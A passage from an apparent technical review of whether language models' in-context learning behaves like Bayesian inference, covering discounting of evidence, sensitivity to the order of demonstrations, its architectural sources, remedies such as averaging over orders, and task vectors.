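The predicted probability of heads is the heads count divided by the total. If the discount factor γ is 1, every flip counts equally, as it should for a coin that never changes. If γ is 0.9, a flip from ten flips ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. In the long run the counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of how many flips the predictor remembers. These are the best-fitting values:

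| Model | Discount factor | Flips remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes models change their behavior more readily, but this is far from certain because the evidence comes from only three pairs of models, with one exception, Mistral.

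Some forgetting is right for this sequence because the coin changes. A shorter memory helps predictions recover faster after the change but makes them more erratic. By a rough calculation, a discount factor of about 0.89 minimizes squared error. Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-2 and the instruction-tuned Mistral are close to that, although the calculation relies on knowing in hindsight that the coin changes exactly once. The other models forget much too quickly. With a factor of 0.31, predictions for a steady coin with 75% heads would have a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, because they would mostly follow the last flip.

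Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, ran a similar test with a die that changes its favoured face after 50 rolls, and with numbers whose average jumps from 2 to −2. All their fitted discount factors were also below 1. The gap between a model and its best-fitting discounted calculation was typically under 13% of the total error, and they conclude that the models update in a principled way but forget. I'd put less weight on that percentage, because the rest of the total is the gap between the discounted calculation and the true probabilities. That gap is bound to be large just after a jump, so a sizeable mismatch between the model and the discounted calculation could still be a small share of the total.

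Both sets of discount factors come from data that contain a change, so they don't show whether models also discount when nothing changes. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coins with a fixed bias. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' predictions often overshot toward 0% or 100%. Discounting alone can't explain the overshooting, because if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the discounted share of heads still averages about 75%.

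Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They showed nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, a record of 64 coin tosses followed by 16 new tosses of the same coin. They worked out how many new tosses the old record was worth by comparing how strongly the model's estimate depended on each. For an exact Bayesian with a fixed coin, the answer is 64. For the models, it was between 20 and 53, so each new toss counted for 1.2 to 3.2 times as much as an old one.

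This apparent discounting doesn't depend only on position. In the main test, the new tosses were on a separate, labeled line. When Li and colleagues instead added them to the end of the old record's line, Llama 3.1 8B's prediction for the next toss didn't depend on them at all. An exact Bayesian's prediction would have a slope of 0.20, rising by 10 percentage points if the share of heads among the new tosses rose by 50. Qwen3-8B had a slope of 0.08, and Qwen3.8-27B had a slope of 0.18, close to the Bayesian value.

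The result for Llama is hard to reconcile with the discount factor of 0.47 that Gupta and colleagues fitted to its instruction-tuned version. With that factor, the last 16 flips would carry practically all the weight. Gupta and colleagues described the flips in sentences, while Li and colleagues used a bare record, so the rate of forgetting seems to depend on how the evidence is laid out as well as on the model. A Bayesian might well take a new line as a sign that something has changed, but would have no reason to ignore the latest flips just because they continue an old line.

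Models can also avoid discounting. When three of the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the old record close to its proper weight of 64 tosses. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave it about the right weight. Adding up counts suits coin tosses better than most few-shot tasks, because no simple count captures all the evidence about the task in a list of labelled film reviews.

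### When the earliest evidence counts most

GPT-3's bias toward recent answers fits the switching model. So do the results in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), where GPT and Gemini models chose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. In tasks without rare events, their rate of choosing the better option depended heavily on the previous outcome but hardly at all on earlier ones. In one task, two trials after the better option had paid more, they chose it only 50–55% of the time. People in the same study drew on outcomes from further back.

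Other experiments find the opposite. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) puts the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items, the rest of which are neutral padding. In four of the model configurations, the evidence changed the stated probability most when it came first. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) finds that Gemma 4 reliably favours what comes first, though the bias is 0.17 nats in one condition and 0.88 in another.

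The Bayesian account can also explain a bias toward early examples. News stories and scientific abstracts often put the main point first, so a model of such text should give early items more weight. But if the account can also explain a bias toward recent examples by pointing to texts that drift, it can accommodate almost any result. Testing it would require measuring how order works in the relevant training text and using that to predict the model's behaviour before observing it.

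Lu and colleagues' experiments on GPT-3 give one reason for doubt. The two sizes of GPT-3 they compared did best with different orders of examples, even though OpenAI had trained both on the same text. Two exact Bayesians that had learned from the same text would agree on the best order, so at least one of the models must have been responding to order in a way that the text didn't justify.

### Learning how order matters

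Transformers can learn rational order effects if their training data call for them. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained small networks on sequences of 30 input-output pairs. Each sequence followed one linear rule at first, then changed to another somewhere between the tenth and twentieth pair. Once a change may have happened, the ideal Bayesian considers every possible change point k, predicts the next output using only the pairs after k, and averages these predictions:

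prediction = Σ αₖ mₖ, summed over the possible change points

Here mₖ is the prediction if the change came after pair k, and αₖ is the posterior probability that it did.

Dudley and colleagues tested the networks on 5,000 sequences in which the rule changed after the twelfth pair. A network given only the range of possible change points had almost the same error as the ideal Bayesian. Before the change, it did worse than a network given the exact change point, because the change could come at any moment. In another version, the new rule was roughly the old one with its signs reversed. A network given the change point used the old pairs to predict the new rule, as a good Bayesian would, instead of discarding them.

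Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained networks only on sequences that followed a single rule, either linear or quadratic, then tested them on sequences that switched from one to the other. The more linear examples came first, the worse the networks did on a quadratic query, and each additional quadratic example helped less than the last. This persistence is roughly what you'd expect of a Bayesian that has never seen a rule change. But the training data contained no mixed sequences, so it didn't determine how the networks should handle them.

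Ordinary text is somewhere between these cases, and nobody knows how often its "tasks" change. But language models can use order when it matters. A quiz that switches tasks at random is a simple hidden Markov model, the kind of process Xie and colleagues used for their documents. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, gave Qwen and Llama models sequences from 234 such processes without further training. The models were often nearly as accurate as a method that knew the true probabilities. They did best when the sequences were fairly predictable and the influence of the current hidden state faded quickly. In the quiz, that influence is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. In the experiments, the models needed much longer sequences when the factor was 0.95 or 0.99.

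These sequences ran to 2,048 observations, though, while a user might supply four demonstrations. Accurate predictions also don't show that a model keeps track of the hidden state. In a follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models with several known algorithms and found that no algorithm matched the models in every setting. They also trained a small transformer on a single process, and it attended mainly to the last few observations. A simple calculation on the last eight observations almost exactly reproduced how the transformer turned its internal state into predictions. A fixed window like this loses little information if old observations soon stop mattering.

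### The permutation test on GINC

GINC, a synthetic dataset built by Xie and colleagues, is a good place to look for rational order effects because the process that generated its documents is fully known. They tested each of ten sets of four demonstrations in all 24 orders and found differences of 10 to 40 points between orders.

Part of this could be exact Bayesian behaviour. In GINC's documents, the entity (such as "Einstein") stays the same at each step with probability at least 0.9, so it can carry over a line break. The last token of one demonstration and the first token of the next are two steps apart, so a predictor fitted to the documents should assign a probability of at least 0.81 to the entity staying the same. In the prompts, however, each demonstration starts with an entity drawn at random from ten.

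This matters when the query is ambiguous, which will happen often in this test because GINC's 100 hidden states share a vocabulary of only 50 tokens. Suppose the query fits two entities equally well, and the last demonstration was about one of them. If any change of entity is equally likely to lead to each of the ten, the exact predictor favours the entity from the last demonstration by about 44 to 1, although the right odds for the prompt are even. Moving that demonstration to the front would remove most of this bias and could change the answer.

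But the network in this test was the four-layer transformer, which predicted new documents noticeably worse than the larger ones. Its sensitivity to order could just as well come from a poor approximation of the exact predictor. Xie and colleagues report only the network's accuracy, which isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

A better test would compute the exact prediction for each of the 240 prompts. For each concept θ, one updates the probability b of every hidden state h after each token:

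bₜ(h) ∝ P(tokenₜ | h) × Σ P(h | h′, θ) bₜ₋₁(h′), summed over the previous states h′

The same calculation gives the probability of the whole prompt under each concept, and therefore the posterior over concepts. With five concepts and 100 hidden states, it tracks only 500 numbers. One could compare the network's probabilities with the exact ones for every order of the examples. The order effect is rational if both change in the same direction and by similar amounts. If the network's probabilities change but the exact ones barely do, the effect is an error in the network. Comparing only the spread in accuracy wouldn't be enough, because two predictors can be equally sensitive to order and still do best with different orders.

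The test should also be run on the 12- and 16-layer transformers. Approximation errors should shrink as networks fit the documents better, while a rational order effect should approach its exact size. Xie and colleagues also trained networks on a version of GINC without the extra tendency for entities to persist. If order matters much less in that version, the carried-over entities are probably responsible for the order effect. None of this would take much compute, since Arora and colleagues have already retrained small models of several sizes on GINC.

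### Worked solutions that build on one another

In a mathematics textbook, the second worked solution often relies on the first. It may use a theorem without restating it, or apply the same trick to a harder problem. Even if the task is known, the second solution is then more probable after the first than on its own. The solutions therefore aren't independent given the task, and rearranging them could lose information.

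Order effects grow with the number of worked solutions in a prompt, and Chung and colleagues think this is because the model learns from the solutions as a student would. On this view, each solution should be easy for the model to understand and should lead smoothly to the next. Their ordering method represents each problem as a point in space and looks for the path through all the points that bends least. It improved accuracy by up to 5.42 percentage points on a mathematics task with 64 examples.

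There is some other evidence that models learn methods from the solutions. When Chung and colleagues increased the number of geometry examples from 16 to 128, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.1%, and the model wrote 24% less reasoning before answering. But this result concerns the number of examples, not their order.

The ordering results don't yet show that easy problems should come first. A path bends just as much when you follow it backwards, so if Chung and colleagues measure bending in the usual way, their method scores an easy-to-hard order the same as its exact reverse. Running the same examples in both directions would test whether direction matters. If only smoothness matters, the two orders should do equally well, but a model that has learned from textbooks should do better when the problems get harder. Such a model should also predict that the query will be harder than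 the last example, so it might do worse on an easy query after examples that get steadily harder than after the same examples in random order.

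## When order effects come from the architecture

Order effects could also mean that a language model only approximates the Bayesian calculation, because the way a transformer reads a prompt lets the order of the demonstrations affect the result. In that case, they would be errors, and we can ask where in the network they arise, how much they hurt performance and how to remove them.

### How order gets into the network

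A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Most of its operations handle each token separately, so they can't depend on order. But attention gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, with more weight on those that match it better. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms either. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore trace all position effects to positional encodings and the causal mask, which are both additions to attention.

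A positional encoding tells the network where each token stands. Many current models use rotary encoding, which rotates a token's numbers by an angle proportional to its position, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. In the simplest case, with two numbers per token and two tokens that would otherwise match perfectly,

match = s × cos(θ × distance)

With s = 2 and θ = 0.1, a token five places back has a match of 1.76, and one ten places back has a match of 1.08. Attention exponentiates these and rescales them to add up to one, which gives weights of 0.66 and 0.34. If the two tokens come from demonstrations that favour different tasks, the later demonstration has nearly twice the influence, and swapping them reverses the advantage. (Real models combine many rotation speeds, so their matches don't fall off this smoothly.)

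The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Without it, a network in training could look up the next word it was supposed to predict. But the mask also means that the network processes the first demonstration without information about the later ones. If a prompt starts with "France: Paris" and continues with "Turkey: Ankara", the network cannot yet determine, when it processes "Paris", whether the task is capitals or largest cities. If Turkey comes first, the network can already represent "Paris" as a capital. The query can attend to both demonstrations in either case, but the representations it attends to depend on the order.

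The causal mask makes the output depend on the order of the examples even in a network without positional encodings, as long as there are at least two layers. In the first layer, the last token of the prompt averages over raw tokens, so their order makes no difference. From the second layer on, it averages over representations that depend on what came before each token.

Language models can infer token positions from the mask alone. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that models without positional encodings were competitive with standard ones and that their internal states contained information about each token's position. They suspect that the mask lets the model infer how many tokens precede each one. For example, a token that attends equally to all n tokens so far gives each a weight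 of 1/n, so the model can recover n from the weight on the first token. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that this wouldn't be possible without the mask.

The mask also favours whatever comes first. Suppose a prompt has three demonstrations of one token each, and every token attends equally to everything it can see. This table shows how much of the last token's information comes from each demonstration:

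| Layers of attention | First demonstration | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The first demonstration gains influence because its information reaches the last token both directly and through the other two demonstrations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that as layers are added, the first token's share of the influence approaches 1 regardless of the text. Their proof covers networks made only of attention. Ordinary transformers also carry each token's own representation forward from layer to layer, which should weaken the effect.

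Rotary encoding generally has the opposite effect, favoring nearby text. To separate the two influences, Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and compared normal attention with a version in which the documents couldn't attend to one another. The mask mostly helped when the right document was far from the end of the prompt, and rotary encoding mostly helped when it was near the end.

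This could explain why GPT-3 favoured recent answers while Gemma 4 favoured whatever came first. But like the explanation based on patterns in the training text, it fits either result unless someone works out the balance for a particular model in advance.

### What an order effect costs

The martingale tests check whether a model is exactly Bayesian. In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, Leon Chlon and colleagues ask how much log loss a model incurs by not being exactly Bayesian. An earlier version attributed order effects to positional encodings and derived a limit on the encodings' effect, assuming that order influences the prediction only through the correlation between tokens and their position signals. The main argument of the June 2026 version is an identity that holds whatever causes the order effect, and the earlier calculation remains in an appendix as an illustration.

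Let b be the exact Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction with the demonstrations in order g, and q̄ the average of q_g over orders. The regret of a prediction is here its KL divergence from b. Then

average over g of KL(b‖q_g) = KL(b‖q̄) + J

J = Σ b(y) × [log q̄(y) − average over g of log q_g(y)], summed over the possible answers y

So the average regret of a single order equals the regret of the averaged prediction plus J, the average regret added by having to pick one order. J can't be negative, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

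Suppose the correct probability of "Canberra" is 0.7, and the model gives 0.6 with one order and 0.8 with the other. The regret is 0.022 nats for the first and 0.028 for the second, or about 0.025 on average. The averaged prediction is 0.7 and has no regret, so averaging the two orders removes all 0.025 nats. When there are two answers and the average is about right, J is roughly the variance across orders divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the averaged probability. Here that gives 0.01/0.42, or 0.024.

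Averaging doesn't always work this well. In the capitals example, the exact answer was 0.87. If a model gives exactly that with France first but 0.75 with Turkey first, the average regret is 0.022 nats. The averaged prediction, 0.81, still has a regret of 0.013, so J is only 0.009. Averaging beats a randomly chosen order, as it always must, but here it does worse than putting France first.

The identity also holds for predictors that are far from Bayesian, so it isn't evidence that language models are Bayesian. Evidence for that has to show that KL(b‖q̄) is small, which requires a task where someone can calculate b. A small J means only that the order of the demonstrations makes little difference to the log loss.

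The identity also does not justify large order effects, because they require higher regret. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the predictions for two random orders is at most twice the average regret. When there are two possible answers, the difference between predictions is the difference in the probability of either answer. A model with an average regret of 0.005 nats therefore has a root-mean-square difference of at most 10 percentage points between orders. If that difference is 40 points, the average regret must be at least 0.08 nats.

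### How close the predictions are

Chlon and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B's predictions are close to Bayesian ones. They gave the model sequences of random symbols, averaged its next-symbol predictions over several orders of the symbols, and compared the averages with two formulas. For h heads in n coin tosses, the Bayesian formula they used gives heads a probability of (h + ½)/(n + 1), while the maximum-likelihood formula uses the observed share, h/n. After four heads in four tosses, the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 1.

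With four observations of two possible symbols, the model's predictions were 0.011 bits from the Bayesian formula and about 0.145 bits from the maximum-likelihood one. With four possible symbols, the distances were 0.12 and 0.88 bits. The Bayesian formula's advantage nearly vanished by 64 observations because the two formulas converge.

Maximum likelihood is a weak baseline, though. In 52% of the two-symbol cases with four observations, one of the symbols hadn't appeared yet, so maximum likelihood gave it zero probability. (Chlon and colleagues mixed a little uniform probability into every prediction to keep the distances finite.) Any sensible rule that avoided zero probabilities would probably have looked much more Bayesian than maximum likelihood did. Their other comparison, with the add-one rule (h + 1)/(n + 2), gave much smaller differences that sometimes went the other way. But the add-one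 rule is also Bayesian, with a uniform prior, so this comparison can't count against the Bayesian account.

A test on linear regression is harder to pass. The Bayesian prediction is less certain when the few examples leave the line poorly determined, whereas ordinary least squares ignores this uncertainty. With four examples, Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the Bayesian prediction than to least squares in 95% of cases, but it still wasn't close, at 0.77 bits away compared with 1.43 for least squares.

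### Resetting the positions

Chlon and colleagues also changed the position numbers that Qwen2.5-7B received, without changing its weights or the prompt text. Normally the numbers run from the start of the prompt to the end. Here they restarted at each demonstration, so the model still had the order of the words within a demonstration but no longer had a separate position for each demonstration. The experiment used 64 test items, each with sixteen demonstrations shown in sixteen orders.

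They compared two tasks. In one, order carried no information. In the other, the first example determined how to answer.

| Task | Positions | Variance across orders | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-free | normal | 0.0051 | 0.616 |
| Order-free | reset at each demonstration | 0.00024 | 0.636 |
| First example matters | normal | 0.0022 | 0.124 |
| First example matters | reset at each demonstration | 0.0105 | 0.660 |

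On the order-free task, resetting the positions cut the variance about 21-fold, lowering the standard deviation from about 7 percentage points to 1.6. On the other task, where the position signal is essential, resetting them raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats, nearly as bad as the 0.69 of a coin toss.

Resetting the positions made the model's predictions vary less with order on the order-free task but did not make them more accurate. By the approximation above, order sensitivity accounted for roughly 0.012 nats of the model's log loss, but the reset raised the loss by 0.020 nats, probably because the model had never seen position numbers like these in training. Giving each demonstration a random starting position raised the loss more, by 0.067 nats, and left the variance about the same.

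The experiment also can't show whether the original order effect was an error. A model that had learned from ordinary text to give recent evidence more weight would need position information to do so, and resetting the positions would remove that effect too.

Using a single order did much less harm on MMLU, the test of school and university subjects. With eight demonstrations, averaging over sixteen orders lowered the log loss by 0.0023 nats compared with a typical single order. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could easily be chance. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, 319 were wrong in every order. Picking the best order for each question, which requires knowing the answers, would have corrected only the other 40, raising accuracy on the 1,200 questions by 3.3 points.

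Nobody knows the exact Bayesian prediction for an MMLU question, so this result measures only J. Qwen2.5-7B's predictions on MMLU could be far from Bayesian even if the order of its demonstrations barely hurts its performance.

On multiple-choice questions made from GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, order cost more:

| Orders averaged | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | 1.542 | 1.516 | 1.502 | 1.495 |

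Each doubling of the number of orders averaged reduces the loss by about half as much as the previous doubling. If this pattern continues, averaging can reduce the loss by at most about 0.05 nats, and two orders already provide half of that. Accuracy stayed near 43% throughout, so averaging made the model's confidence more appropriate without changing many answers.

### Is the encoding or the mask to blame?

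Chlon and colleagues go further and argue that order sensitivity comes from a transformer's positional encoding and not from its architecture. They trained small four-layer transformers on coin tosses, with either no positional encoding or one of four common types. Without an encoding, the variance across orders was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero apart from rounding error. With any of the four encodings, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶.

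The zero was guaranteed, however, because these networks predicted from a pooled summary of the whole sequence, which ignores order when there is no encoding. A language model predicts from its last token and uses a causal mask, and Haviv and colleagues' models learned positions in that setting without an encoding. So the experiment shows that adding an encoding to an order-free network can make it sensitive to order, but not that removing the encoding from a language model would make it order-free.

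The variances with an encoding are also tiny. A variance of 10⁻⁶ is a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the order-free task. Training on coin tosses, where order never matters, left almost no order effects. The transformer in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* is an even clearer case, because it had both rotary encoding and a full causal mask and still barely responded to the order of its examples. The fine-tuned models in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* likewise learned to ignore order in the odd-one-out task. These results suggest that the architecture makes order effects possible, but training largely determines their size.

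Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*, blame the causal mask and mention positional encodings only in a footnote. Their own experiment implicates both. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 Large on a collection of language tasks and counted how often shuffling the demonstrations changed a prediction:

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Predictions changed by shuffling | Average score |
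|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 43.4 |
| Symmetric positions | 30% | 38.4 |
| Order-free mask | 10% | 44.8 |
| Both changes | 0% | 45.1 |

Changing the positions alone didn't help, which looks like the opposite of what Chlon and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-7B. The models, encodings and amounts of retraining all differ, so the results may not conflict. The tasks could also matter. When the answer depends only on how often each symbol has appeared, a demonstration means the same thing whatever surrounds it, so the mask hides little that matters. A demonstration like "France: Paris" is more informative once the model has seen "Turkey: Ankara", so the mask should matter more for tasks like that.

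Results on a related problem suggest that the mask can have large effects. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 language models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and the options. In the second layout, the mask prevents the model from using the passage to interpret the options.

The gap was 2.3 points in Flan-T5 models, which read the prompt without a causal mask, and almost zero in BERT-style models, which have no causal mask at all. These models also differ in training and size, so the direct interventions are better evidence. When Ok and Lee blocked the options from attending to the passage in the good layout, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. In the bad layout, repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

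They also considered whether the models were more used to seeing passages first. Base and instruction-tuned models had nearly identical gaps, and five demonstrations in the unfamiliar layout raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. This doesn't fully exclude familiarity, because passages could already come before questions more often in the base models' training text. These prompts also reorder the parts of a question rather than interchangeable demonstrations, so the effect may not be the same size in few-shot prompting.

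### Averaging, redesigning and searching

There are three main ways to deal with unwanted order effects:

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictions over several orders | Order carries no information about the answer | One reading of the prompt per order |
| Use attention that ignores order | The same | Access to the network's internals, and usually retraining |
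| Search for a good order | An order that works on labelled examples will work on new queries | Labelled data and many trial runs for each task |

Averaging predictions over different orders is the simplest method, and it works with any model that outputs probabilities. Eight demonstrations have 40,320 orders, but a sample is enough for most purposes because the standard deviation of the averaged prediction falls with the square root of the number of orders sampled. Long written answers are harder to average than choices between labels because each order may produce different wording.

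Redesigning attention removes the variation due to order entirely, but not every design predicts well. The simplest approach processes each demonstration in isolation, so "Turkey: Ankara" can't help clarify "France: Paris". Another lets all the demonstrations attend to one another, but this gives each one access to its own answer, so the network can't learn by predicting the answers in its demonstrations. Fang and colleagues avoid both problems by encoding each demonstration twice, first alone and then using the encodings of all the others.

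After fine-tuning, this design averaged 42.4 across seven groups of tasks, compared with 41.9 for ordinary GPT-2 Large and 38.1 for one of the designs that isolate demonstrations. The advantage over the ordinary model is too small to mean much, but it was larger on tasks from unfamiliar domains, 48.4 to 43.6. Running time was almost unchanged, and doubling the input length increased memory use by 14%.

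In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) adapt existing models to treat the options in a multiple-choice question as an unordered set. Every option starts at the same position number, and the options can't attend to one another. Fine-tuning took one to four hours on a single processor for each model and dataset. Exact invariance to order still requires high numerical precision, because the rounding error in a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms.

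PINE, a method from Wang and colleagues, removes the effect of input order without retraining. It lets documents attend to one another in both directions and gives them new position numbers based on relevance, with the most relevant placed closest. PINE improved Llama 3 70B's accuracy by 8 to 10 points when the model had to judge which of two pieces of reasoning was better. Wang and colleagues tested it on answers, documents, chemical properties and the conditions of mathematics problems, but not on few-shot demonstrations.

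An order-free network can still fail to be Bayesian, because ignoring the order of past data doesn't guarantee the martingale property. In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that several earlier designs, including the one used by Ye and colleagues, lack this guarantee. They also compared an order-free mask with a causal one on artificial regression data. The two did about equally well on sequences no longer than those in training. On longer ones, the causal version did about 10% better, and it needed up to 20% less training.

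The causal mask that makes the first demonstration special also greatly reduces computation when a model appends its own outputs to its input, which makes long outputs practical. Under the mask, adding a demonstration can't change the representations of earlier ones, so the network can store and reuse them. In an order-free network, every new demonstration changes the representations of all the others, so the network has to recompute them. For a sequence of length T, the work then grows as T³, compared with T² under a causal mask.

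Another approach is to keep the model's sensitivity to order and exploit it by searching for a good order. Batorski and Swoboda give each demonstration a score and use the Plackett–Luce model to build an order one place at a time, choosing among the remaining demonstrations with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. After each round of sampling, they adjust the scores to favour the best fifth of the orders. Because one set of scores can't express a rule like "put B second if A is first", they also tried mixtures of several sets.

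Much of the benefit comes from trying many orders. On the classification tasks with four demonstrations, picking the best of the same number of random orders achieved nearly all of the method's 2.4-point gain. With 32 demonstrations, where random sampling covers a much smaller share of the possible orders, random search achieved 1.7 points of the method's 2.7-point gain. On GSM8K with four demonstrations, the method scored 40.9%, compared with 36.1% for random search and 35.5% for the original order.

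A successful search finds an order in which the model's errors happen to do little harm on one task, but it doesn't make the model more Bayesian. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the same order may not suit another model. Averaging over orders needs no labelled data and is more predictable, but it can't match the best order when one order is much better than the rest.

### When averaging destroys information

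The identity behind averaging assumes that the correct prediction is the same in every order, which is not true of a list such as "apples: 1, pears: 2, plums: 3". A model that continued the list by adding one to the last number would correctly answer 4 for "figs", but averaging its predictions over all six orders would give 4 a probability of only one third.

The loss can also be too small to notice. In the quiz with a 10% chance of switching between capitals and largest cities, the correct probability of capitals was 0.43 with "Turkey: Ankara" first and 0.57 with it last. Averaging gives 0.50 for both orders, which adds about 0.01 nats of regret to predictions that had none.

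A lower log loss after averaging doesn't prove that the order was irrelevant. The averaged prediction always does at least as well as the shuffled prompts do on average, even if shuffling has ruined most of them. Comparing it with the original order is more useful. On MMLU, averaging lowered the log loss by 0.0031 nats relative to the original order, but the confidence interval included zero.

Averaging over orderings is therefore safest when the demonstrations are random draws from a dataset. Order matters for chronological records, worked solutions that build on one another, and tasks where the first example sets the rule. In these cases, one should keep the parts of the order that matter but can still average over the rest, for example by leaving the first demonstration in place and shuffling the others.

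## Whether models contain a representation of the task

A model can be sensitive to order when it shouldn't be and still work out what task its demonstrations share. Nearly all the evidence so far has come from models' answers. Researchers have also looked inside networks for a state that represents the task, and it helps to separate three claims, because each needs its own evidence:

- **The predictions look like inference.** Testing this takes only the model's output and a Bayesian calculation to compare it with.
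- **Some internal state summarizes the demonstrations.** Researchers usually test this with a *probe*, a simple predictor trained to read the summary from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt.
- **That state causes the predictions.** Here researchers have to change the state while leaving the prompt alone, and check that the answer changes as it would if the task had changed.

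In the capitals example, one number, the log odds, summarizes the demonstrations perfectly. But a network could give the Bayesian answer without computing that number, by using the demonstrations directly for every query, or it could compute the number and not use it.

### Task vectors and function vectors

If a state sums up the task, a model that has the state shouldn't need the demonstrations any more. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this with prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →":

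1. They gave the model the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the last arrow's hidden state at one layer. (A token's hidden state is the list of numbers that represents it at that layer.)
2. They gave the model the real query, "Corn →", with no demonstrations, and overwrote the arrow's hidden state at that layer with the saved one.

The saved state is the *task vector*. Because it comes from a prompt about plums, it can't contain the answer for corn. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting. Without the vector or the demonstrations, the models reached only 10–20%.

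Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector from one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. When the demonstrations changed verbs to the past tense and the vector came from a prompt about "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector in 77% and 78% of cases. So the state causes the predictions for these tasks.

A task vector may or may not resemble a posterior over possible tasks. If it does, a vector taken after "France: Paris" alone should lead the model to give both Canberra and Sydney substantial probability for Australia, because Paris is both France's capital and its largest city. A vector taken after "Turkey: Ankara" should favor Canberra, because Ankara is the capital but not the largest city. Hendel and colleagues measured accuracy, which can't show whether the vector encodes the right amount of uncertainty.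 They found that 50 vectors for the same task, each from different demonstrations, lay closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from attention heads instead. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average:

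effect of the head = P(right answer with the replacement) − P(right answer without it)

In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the *function vector* was the sum of the outputs of the ten heads, out of 448, with the largest average effect. Adding this vector about a third of the way through the network raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% without demonstrations, and from 39.1% to 90.8% with shuffled ones. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8% without demonstrations, and from 52.3% to 96.5% with shuffled ones. These tests covered only queries that the model could already answer with ten correct demonstrations.

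The vector also works in ordinary prose. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector starts a computation rather than simply carrying the answer. *Attention Mean Fields* (*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, 2026) finds such heads without replacement experiments, and seven to ten of the ten heads it selects stay the same when the prompts change.

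A function vector is averaged over many prompts, which removes whatever is particular to one set of demonstrations or one order. So although it is good evidence that a network can represent a task, we can learn little from it about what the network infers from a particular prompt.

### Is one vector enough?

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from all the others. They derive this for networks with a simplified form of attention. Given one demonstration with input x and output y, both lists of numbers, such a network estimates the task as the matrix

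W = y xᵀ

This matrix turns every input into a multiple of y, so it can't represent a task that runs in both directions, such as swapping upper and lower case. W would have to turn "a" into "A" and "A" into "a". Both vectors would then have to be multiples of y, and the swap would work only if they were identical or exact opposites. Blending the demonstrations first doesn't help, because the blend still has one input and one output.

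Llama 7B fails in roughly this way. These are its accuracies with ten demonstrations and with a task vector:

| Task | Demonstrations | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% | 91% |
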